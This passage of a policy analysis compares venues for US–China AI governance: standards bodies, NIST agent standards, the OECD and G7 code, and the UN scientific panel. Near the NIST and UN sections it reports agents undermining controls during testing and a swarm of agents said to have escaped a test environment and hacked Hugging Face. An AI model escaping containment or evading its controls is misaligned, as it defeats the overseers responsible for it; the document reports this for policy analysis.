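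How much Chinese developers depend on the outputs of American models affects how much time defenders have. If they depend on them heavily, blocking distillation should slow them down. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. But defenders who plan for nine months will have less time than they expect if Chinese developers depend on American outputs only a little. The House Homeland Security Committee's report says that Chinese progress relies on extracted capabilities, but also that nobody can still assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity.

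The dispute makes cooperation on testing harder even where the technical case for it is good. A developer that suspects Chinese rivals of harvesting its model's answers will be reluctant to let anyone share details of how the model behaves under attack, since they might help someone copy it or defeat its safeguards. American officials who approve an exchange with Chinese testers would have to defend it to a Congress that has just described Chinese AI as partly stolen. Chinese developers may reasonably wonder whether test results they share would be used as evidence against them. The two governments will have to deal with these suspicions if they are to exchange testing practice directly, outside the network, as they plan.

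## Technical standards bodies, where both countries sit

American and Chinese experts already work together in the committees that write technical standards. A standard is an agreed description of how to make, test or manage something, and it lets a buyer in one country rely on work done in another. AI standards come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

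### How the two bodies make a standard

ISO and IEC are private organisations made up of national bodies, one per country. The American member, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is a private non-profit, while the Chinese member, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), is a government agency. A standard usually starts when a national body proposes a project to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If enough members vote for the project and several promise to provide experts, a working group writes a draft and revises it in response to comments. Each national body then casts one vote on the draft. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, it passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

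Members settle most disagreements before they vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats decisions as unanimous unless otherwise noted. But reaching agreement takes time, and ISO expects a typical standard to take about three years. A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), says this slowness is a particular problem for AI and that committees typically revise a standard only every five years.

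In the ITU, companies can join alongside governments and submit proposals to a study group, which assembles them into a draft. Most technical subjects follow the "alternative approval process". Once the study group consents to a draft, members have four weeks to comment, and if nobody makes a substantive comment, the draft becomes an ITU Recommendation. Subjects with regulatory implications go through a slower process in which only governments decide.

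The final approval stage can take less than two months. A draft benchmark standard for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, came up for consent in late January 2025, according to ITU (2025). The work programme entry for ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) shows that it was approved on 16 March. Members had started writing it in an earlier study period.

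Both bodies' standards are voluntary, but a legislature can make one binding by writing it into law. The EU's AI Act takes a softer approach, in which a company that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. European standards bodies approved the first standard supporting the Act in 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). World Trade Organization rules also push governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards.

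Procurement can have the same effect without a new law, because a supplier that wants a government contract must meet whatever standard the contract names. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to engage with American work on standards for AI agents before those standards influenced procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

### Who holds the offices

Americans hold the senior positions in SC 42. According to ISO, the chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027, and ANSI runs the secretariat. ANSI also runs the parent committee's secretariat. The chair and secretariat manage the agenda, the documents and the search for consensus, but a chair cannot dictate the text of a standard.

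China's positions are one level below the committee, in its working groups. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's listing, China's national standards body, SAC, supplies both the convener and the secretary of working group 5, on computational methods, while an American convenes working group 2, on data. China was also one of the committee's early participating members, and the committee held its inaugural meeting in Beijing in April 2018.

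China backs these positions with a large domestic effort. It has a national committee that mirrors SC 42 and shares its number. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, reported that more than 400 representatives of government, industry and academia attended the mirror committee's meetings in December 2025. SC 42's own plenaries attract about 250 people, in person and online, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

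These figures measure commitment better than influence. SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a user account, so outsiders cannot easily count how many proposals each country makes or how many are accepted. Neither country can outvote the rest of the committee, which had 49 participating members in 2025, up from 39 in August 2024. More than a third of the national bodies involved come from developing countries.

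### Washington's complaint about the ITU

*America's AI Action Plan* accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Documents obtained by the Financial Times support the accusation. The newspaper reported in December 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance. It noted that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. A Chinese supplier would benefit if those governments bought equipment to a specification its engineers had helped write.

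It is harder to show that the companies acted improperly, since ITU rules invite companies to make proposals and American companies do the same in the bodies Washington prefers. The more serious criticism is that weak procedures at the ITU let through poor or politically motivated proposals. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites a 2023 analysis in which Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment reported such complaints. Some major American companies stopped taking part as a result.

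Their departure probably made the problem worse, because the approval process treats silence as agreement and the members who turn up have most of the influence. Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standards bureau, promises in ITU (2025) that consensus determines every step, but companies that are absent cannot object.

The complaint is also hard to check against the public record for newer AI standards. The ITU's entry for the foundation-model benchmark lists no supporting members, and the ITU restricted access to the draft, so an outsider cannot tell from these records whether a Chinese company, an American one or neither wrote most of it. Washington has a good argument for more openness at the ITU, although SC 42's working documents are closed too.

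Procedure only partly explains why Washington prefers industry-led bodies. CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, told the White House that private-sector standards would foster American technological leadership. Schlenoff (2026), in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, quoted this approvingly and described one aim of NIST's work as positioning the United States to "dominate" AI standards. American companies have the money and engineers to do well where industry drafts the standards. They do especially well in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose participants are disproportionately American. In the ITU, by contrast, governments make the final decisions on sensitive subjects, and China can call on the developing countries that support it elsewhere in the UN.

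The complaint about surveillance standards concerns human rights and commercial advantage. Even if it is entirely right, it is not evidence that the ITU would handle a dangerous AI model badly or that SC 42 would handle one well.

### American standards for AI agents

CAISI, which gained a reputation for confrontation from its tests of Chinese models, also works on standards. On 17 February 2026 it launched a programme for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity.

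Schlenoff noted in slides from the summer of 2026 that no consensus standards yet existed for agents. NIST was also trying to speed up AI standards in general by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it opens to public comment before a standards body takes them up. These drafts give American officials a way to shape an international standard before the negotiation begins. The first two covered AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets.

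Much of the programme supports AI adoption, including by helping organisations judge product quality. Stevie Bergman of CAISI told a Washington audience that organisations need to be able to work out which system is best for their purposes, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026).

The work on identity is more relevant to frontier risk. An AI agent often acts with a borrowed password, so nobody can tell afterwards which system acted, or on whose authority. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises the principles NIST published on 27 October to fix this. Each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST wrote these principles for companies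 worried about fraud and stolen credentials, but the same measures would help an operator stop an agent it no longer controlled. They would help much less against an agent that could break into the identity system itself.

CAISI went further that month with voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that these run from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government. They address loss of control directly. However, they are American guidance, not an international standard, and no Chinese developer helped to negotiate them. (CAISI had by then become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because a September executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"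 in federal language.)

### A Chinese evaluation initiative at the ITU

CAICT, one of the institutions behind CnAISDA, chose the ITU's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026 to launch its International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues describe the initiative as a call for organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources.

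It is unclear how much it will achieve. Tanner and colleagues do not report which organisations joined, who would choose the tests, or whether the tests would cover cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAICT's existing platform mostly tests for objectionable content. An open pool is also a poor place for the most dangerous test material.

The ITU's existing standards suggest that the initiative will keep to product quality, at least at first. The benchmark standard of March 2025 is meant to make models comparable and help users choose products. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* explains that a companion standard, approved that December, describes how to run an assessment, from analysing what the assessor needs to publishing the results. Testers could apply that procedure to dangerous capabilities, but it does not require them to look for any.

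SC 42 is in a similar position. Its recent projects include AI incident reporting, risks in generative AI and a series on testing AI systems, all of which could become useful for frontier risk. It is cautious about planning work on anything more advanced. Working group 5, which China convenes, lists a "potential AGI related topic" among its ideas for five or more years ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

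### Three groupings for safety standards

In 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposed that the institutes develop safety standards in three groups of countries at once, because standards bodies were slow and most lacked the institutes' technical expertise. The brief rated each group on speed, legitimacy and expertise.

| Grouping | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
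|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and other signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
| SC 42's worldwide membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how a model works inside |

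The brief assigned the work on thresholds to the allies because like-minded governments could agree sooner and then submit the result to SC 42 to become an international standard. This is practical, but it leaves China out of the first negotiation on thresholds, the subject where its participation matters most. Chinese experts in SC 42 would be reacting to a draft that others had written to suit their own tolerance for risk. They might still accept it if it were technically sound, but they would have less reason to defend it at home.

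For the United States and China, the brief proposed a more modest subject, a plan for handling incidents. The two governments would not have to agree on how much danger is acceptable, and writing the plan together might build some trust. The brief identified American suspicion of Chinese conduct in standards bodies as the main obstacle, which a small group might ease. Because China might be reluctant to join a forum full of American allies, the brief also suggested that the two countries' institutes could meet alone.

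The allied grouping has come closest to existing. The institute network has published guidance on evaluation and run joint tests, including one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists nine of the network's ten members as participants, all except the United States. The guidance and tests do not establish a common safety threshold.

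The brief suggested using preparations for the February 2025 Paris summit to start the US–China group. China had set up its counterpart institute, CnAISDA, by then, but the two countries did not form a joint standards group. The two governments returned to the subject of incidents only in September 2026, through diplomats rather than standards experts.

The brief called for the safety institutes to take a larger part in the worldwide grouping, which already existed. ISO lists the ITU, the OECD and the World Trade Organization among SC 42's partner organisations, but no safety institute. An institute can still contribute through its national body, as NIST does through ANSI, but the institutes cannot contribute this way as a group.

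### A choice that both governments have

Both governments can take a proposal to either SC 42 or the ITU, whichever suits them better, which makes standards a clearer case of possible forum shopping than the institute network. The US preference for industry-led bodies fits the definition well, because Washington expects better results where American companies do the drafting. China's behaviour fits less well, because it convenes a working group in SC 42, launches initiatives at the ITU, and endorsed both venues in its 2025 action plan. The two bodies also coordinate their work, and the ITU's entry for its second foundation-model standard lists SC 42 as a liaison.

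Little of this work yet addresses frontier risk. The work on incident reporting and controls on agents comes closest, but neither venue has produced a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. This is partly because standards bodies move slowly and partly because researchers have not yet developed tests reliable enough to standardise.

The two countries do still share useful material through these bodies. SC 42 has published standards on AI terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, which developers in either country can apply. Shared terms also reduce the risk of misunderstanding over words such as *anquan*. But SC 42 and the ITU do not pass on confidential test results or urgent warnings. Some participants in a July 2026 discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues also thought that the United States and China might split further over standards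 on agents. If Chinese and American agents identified themselves in incompatible ways, investigators would find it harder to trace an agent that had caused damage in the other country.

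## The OECD and the G7 code of conduct

In the OECD and the G7, American experts deal mostly with allies, whereas on the standards committees they have to reach agreement with Chinese experts. Business at OECD, the business body that advises the organisation, describes the OECD on its *China Expert Group* page as representing "likeminded market-based democracies", and the G7 is a smaller group of the same kind. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that such groups can achieve the deepest cooperation on AI. Governments see the technology as central to their security and competitiveness, so a wider body has less common ground.

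If that is right, we would expect the United States to have made the OECD and the G7 its main venues once it turned against the UN. Since 2025 American officials have kept attending and signing, but they have taken their new ideas elsewhere, mainly to partnerships such as Pax Silica.

### From OECD principles to G20 principles

On 22 May 2019, 42 countries adopted the OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence. They were the 36 OECD members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe noted at the time that the signatories included the United States but not China. The first Trump administration therefore supported one of the founding texts of international AI governance.

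The OECD text sets out five principles for those who build or run AI systems:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

Five recommendations to governments follow, on matters such as research funding and skills. None of this is binding.

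A month later, in June 2019, G20 leaders endorsed AI principles based on the OECD text. As a G20 member, China accepted a version of the principles it had not signed at the OECD. It could do this without joining an organisation of market democracies or submitting to the OECD's reviews of how signatories carry out the principles.

Having allies agree on a text first and then take it to a body that includes China looks like a model for later cooperation. This worked in 2019 partly because the text required so little. The United States and China could both agree that AI should be robust and safe because nobody had to say which tests a system must pass or what should happen if it failed.

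### What China can do at the OECD

Since 2007 the OECD has counted China among its five Key Partners; the others are South Africa, Indonesia, India and Brazil. Key Partners are not members, and their access varies by committee. According to the OECD, each committee draws up a strategy for choosing which partners to invite. A government that comes as an "invitee" attends one meeting at a time, and only for non-confidential items.

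China has had a firmer place in some fields. An older OECD brochure, *Active with China*, counted eleven significant bodies and projects in which China took part as a member, associate or participant, and seven legal instruments to which it adhered. The OECD's *People's Republic of China* lists science and technology, competition policy, taxation and statistics among the fields in which China participates.

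China has not taken up such a place in AI governance. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to its AI principles, and OECD (2024) named eight that had done so by December 2023, including Egypt and Singapore but not China. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Adherence therefore does not strictly require OECD membership or a democratic government.

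China is also not a founding member of the integrated partnership that the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD formed in July 2024. Brazil and India, which have the same OECD partner status as China, are both founding members. There is no public sign that China has asked to join or that the OECD has invited it. China says it opposes exclusive groupings, which gives it a reason not to ask.

### The Hiroshima code and the companies that report under it

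The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. The main product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* turns them into questions about how a company assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information. The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not verify them or certify the companies. Governments outside the G7 can support the process through a Friends Group, which started in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

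The Biden administration backed all of this. In 2024 the G7 members asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how companies applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Trump had been back in office for less than three weeks when the reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025, a date recorded in CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce still published reports on 15 April.

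None of the 60 reports on the OECD list at the end of November 2026 came from China. Thirty-five of the reports were published that year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each filed a second time.

Chinese companies may not have been eligible to report. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a reporting organisation to be based in an eligible jurisdiction, and it is unclear whether China qualifies. Eligibility does not depend on OECD membership, since the Indian company Infosys has reported and India is not a member.

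The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. OECD (2026) describes a simpler form, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use them, and with new coverage of AI agents. In its press release, the OECD stressed small and medium-sized firms and the adoption of AI across industries. The reports published in 2026 reflect that aim and include those of the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The French developer Mistral AI had pledged a report but not published one by the end of November. A wider range of reports may help customers choose suppliers, but it adds little to what governments know about the most capable models.

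### What Washington signed before Évian

In June 2025, at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7 leaders issued their first text on AI of Trump's second term. They promised to build on the Hiroshima process and to raise awareness of the reporting framework. They even described their work with developing countries as "in line with the United Nations Global Digital Compact". A month later, *America's AI Action Plan* criticized vague codes of conduct. This criticism could apply to the Hiroshima code, but the plan does not name it.

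American officials continued to endorse the code after that. In December 2025 the G7 digital ministers, meeting in Montréal, recognised the reporting framework as a source of transparency through companies' "voluntary actions". They met again in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 of the framework launched, and commended the revised framework, calling it "a key multi-stakeholder platform". *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the United States among the participants in Paris.

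The Paris declaration also addressed frontier risk more directly than its predecessor. The ministers acknowledged that malicious actors might use AI to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised to discuss with members of the institute network and the OECD how to make frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

A 2024 G7 action plan referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but at Kananaskis, Montréal and Paris, governments wrote "secure, responsible and trustworthy", much as the institute network dropped "safety" from its name. The OECD kept "safe" in its press release on version 2.0, so it seems to be governments that prefer the new wording, which also suits Washington's preference.

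In Paris, the main dispute with the United States was over the environment. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that the final text addressed AI's environmental impact only in terms of energy consumption. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said the United States did not accept at the start of the talks that the subject needed discussion. The Americans made some concessions on this point and then accepted the declaration.

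### Évian and the executives' offer

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, less than three weeks later. IISD's *G7 recommits to development investment finance to drive shared prosperity* lists statements on subjects from critical minerals to cancer, but none on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues observed that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process.

The G7 leaders addressed frontier AI in one paragraph of their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks further, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing in light of recent frontier models. In a separate call on protecting minors, they wanted chatbot providers to apply safety settings for children by default.

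Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France built the agenda to avoid subjects, including broad digital governance, on which the United States would not engage or would take a position its partners could not accept. The French organisers may therefore have left the Hiroshima code out in advance. If so, its absence reflects what they expected of Washington and does not show that the United States vetoed the code or would have done so.

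Company executives made the summit's most concrete proposal on AI. On 17 June the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other companies. It was only the second time that G7 leaders had met business figures in a formal summit session, according to *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026).

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States and working closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Sam Altman of OpenAI told them: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which quotes all three, points out that the companies have a commercial interest in common rules, because differing national rules break up their market.

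Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, afterwards described to reporters a forum in which democratic countries would try to establish AI safety standards under American leadership. He said these standards would help ensure continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The offer was timely because the Trump administration had just imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Lehane also said that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea, but PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reported soon after the lunch that nobody else present had publicly described the discussion. Trump called the meeting excellent and said the United States was leading China, but his remarks, as Axios reported them, did not commit him to the forum.

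Brookings wanted the G7 to accept the offer only if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. It cited the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and which can get countries that ignore them blacklisted in financial markets. Lehane's version also contains a kind of enforcement, but it would fall on foreign governments, which might fear losing access to American models if they stayed outside the standards. It states no penalty for American developers that break them.

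### Dislike of commitments, or of their content

American conduct could mean that the United States dislikes governance commitments of any kind, even among allies, or that it objects only to what particular texts contain.

The Évian summit offers some support for the first. Chatham House argues that the G7 can use its influence only when its members can discuss any subject, and that they have not been able to do so since Trump's second term began. The Trump administration also declined to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 and to back the second *International AI Safety Report*, although neither was binding.

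The G7 ministerial texts fit the second reading better. Between June 2025 and May 2026 the United States joined three G7 texts that included praise for the Hiroshima code, two of them after the Action Plan. Its negotiators bargained over energy in Paris and then accepted the result. A government opposed to joint texts on principle could have stayed out. The texts Washington accepted consistently focus on voluntary reporting, security and wider adoption of AI, and contain little about the environment.

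The second reading is therefore more likely, but the signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. None of these texts required the American government to do anything, and companies fill in the reports. Washington has shown that it will praise a voluntary code, but it has not yet been asked in the G7 to accept a real obligation whose content it liked. An American-led standards forum would be a better test, and so will the American presidency of the G7 in 2027, when Washington can decide whether to put the code back before the leaders.

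### Access, frontier risk and exchange with China

The United States could choose freely among these venues. It stayed in both the OECD and the G7 but took new projects to its own partnerships, a mild form of forum shopping. The G7 is closed to China. The examples of Egypt and Saudi Arabia suggest that China could at least have sought to adhere to the OECD's AI principles, so it seems to have stayed out partly by choice.

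Both bodies deal with frontier risk to a limited degree. The code's questions on risk assessment and incidents are relevant to the most capable models, but nobody verifies the answers, and the new version is also aimed at firms that will never build such a model. Testers could get more use from the planned talks on comparing risk frameworks and from information sharing in the cyber expert group, but so far both are only intentions.

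The United States and China exchange very little information through the G7 code's reporting process. Chinese developers can read what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own practices, but the OECD tells companies to leave out anything confidential, and no Chinese company submits a report. Both governments endorsed the 2019 AI principles, but these are too general for a tester or a ministry to act on.

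## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The OECD and the G7 can meet without China, but at the United Nations neither the United States nor China can exclude the other. Every member state has an equal vote in the General Assembly, and both countries are permanent members of the Security Council with a veto. A government that limits its participation at the UN therefore does so by choice.

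### When Washington used the UN

In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and the Assembly adopted both by consensus. The American resolution, adopted in March, promoted safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and called on governments to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, focused on capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping poorer countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern a technology. It also asked for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China could later cite against American export controls.

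The two resolutions overlapped a good deal. Both tied AI to development, left out military uses, and set no limits on the most capable models. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution.

The United States also took AI to the Security Council. It held the Council's rotating presidency that December and made a briefing on AI a signature event, according to the United Nations transcript service. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked him for American leadership in AI governance. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, objected at the same meeting to a small number of countries deciding how the world governs AI. At that point both governments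 were still making their case at the UN.

### What resolution 79/325 created

In September 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's work. Member states committed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

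| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | All 193 member states, with companies, academics and civil society |
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss governance and share good practice |
| Output | A yearly report and shorter thematic briefs | Discussion, with no power to bind anyone |
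| Excluded | Military AI; prescriptions to governments | Military AI |
| Duration | Members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029 | Sessions in July 2026 and May 2027 |

Anyone except UN employees could apply to join the panel. In its *Open Call for Candidates*, the UN promised to weigh expertise, region and gender, to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, and to allow no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same employer. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the South African site IT-Online. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

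The panel reviews other people's research, so it cannot test a model itself or require a developer to hand over results. It is also not allowed to tell governments what to do. Negotiators had clarified by June that its yearly report would be "non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

The UN General Assembly's draft of July 2025 limits both bodies to the non-military domain. This limit suits frontier risk poorly, because a model that can break into a power company's network is equally useful to a criminal gang and an army. The panel can describe the capability but not how armed forces are using it.

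The Dialogue's future is also less certain than the panel's. The panel has a three-year mandate, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the Dialogue currently has only one more session assured, in New York in May 2027. Member states will review the Global Digital Compact at the same time, so any government that wants to end or change the Dialogue will have an early opportunity.

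### From consensus to a recorded vote

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which criticized UN bodies, a month before the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. Even so, the American delegation let the resolution pass. The delegation was willing to vote alone, because on the same morning it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

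American policy hardened over the following months. At a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that he called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and offered to help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch ceremony the next day, although Microsoft and Meta spoke there.

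China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attended both meetings. At the Council he condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS reads as a reference to American export controls. In his speech at the launch, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), he called the August resolution a significant step forward in global AI governance.

When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no.

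The American representative stated a "strong objection to the establishment" of the panel as then constituted. She said both the panel and the Dialogue went beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and urged the organisation to return to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States also complained of authoritarian influence over international bodies and of a "nontransparent" selection, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The panel still has two American members, as many as its rules allow.

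China's representative supported the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries with which China aligns itself, regretted that anyone had called a vote. In its statement, the group asked for national sovereignty, affordable finance, technology transfer and access to data, and it mentioned managing risks once, in a list.

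American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to The Republic, so the Assembly did not split into American and Chinese camps. Australia, Canada, South Korea and the EU, which all belong to the network of testing institutes with the United States, joined a statement welcoming the panel. They share American worries about dangerous models and test them with American colleagues, and they evidently saw no conflict between that work and a scientific panel at the UN.

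### The panel's first work and the doubts about its independence

The panel published a preliminary report at the start of July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. Tanner and colleagues list its seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety. According to the report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. The report also estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

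This brings the panel closer to frontier risk than most UN governments' priorities would suggest. The panel went further in September, with a thematic brief on agents that act against their operators' intentions. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the brief described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face that July.

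The co-chairs declined to recommend any policies in the July report, saying that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This may protect the panel, but it also means the report gives ministries no advice on what to do about AI agents that nobody can reliably control.

Tucker, Dignum and others argued in Tech Policy Press in July 2026, in an article that Tanner and colleagues cite, that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Ukraine abstained from the February vote on the panel because of a member nominated by Russia who, it said, has close links with Russian institutions and manages a leading state-owned bank. The British representative voted for the panel but asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement.

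These objections deserve different weight. A single member with a conflict of interest can do little on a panel of 40, provided the others can see what he contributes and overrule him. That makes the British request for published procedures more important, because they would let outsiders see whether a government had softened a finding. The American complaint about selection is harder to judge. The UN published its criteria and held an open call, but it also gave weight to governments' nominations, and applicants could not know how much.

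Another criticism is that the limit of two members per nationality might exclude outstanding experts, as Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned. This is a real drawback because AI research is concentrated in a few countries. But the limit also stops either the United States or China from filling the panel, which should reassure a government that fears an adversary's influence.

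The panel's agreement with the *International AI Safety Report* should not count as fully independent confirmation, because Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel. The agreement could still be useful. The United States withheld its backing from the report's second edition and voted against appointing the panel, but American officials now face two reviews, by groups with different memberships, that describe many of the same dangers.

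### Geneva, where governments put capacity-building first

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

The ranking matches what China says at the UN, but China may not have caused it. A government with few computers and few engineers has its own reasons to ask for both before it asks for rules on models it will not build. The result is also limited as evidence, because respondents chose to write in and "safety" can mean protecting children from chatbots as well as preventing a biological attack. Still, it suggests that if governments alone set the Dialogue's agenda, frontier risk will compete for time with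 subjects that more of them care about.

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of the four themes in Geneva. The others were AI's opportunities and implications, the divide between countries that have AI and those that lack it, and human rights and oversight. China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke on the divide. *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says he defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose its AI products without being "coerced into taking sides". He seems to have been answering the American campaign to spread its technology abroad.

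The United States missed the launch but sent working-level representatives to the meeting. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. So at the first meeting open to every government, the two countries that build most of the leading models talked mainly about who would use AI and which country's AI they would buy.

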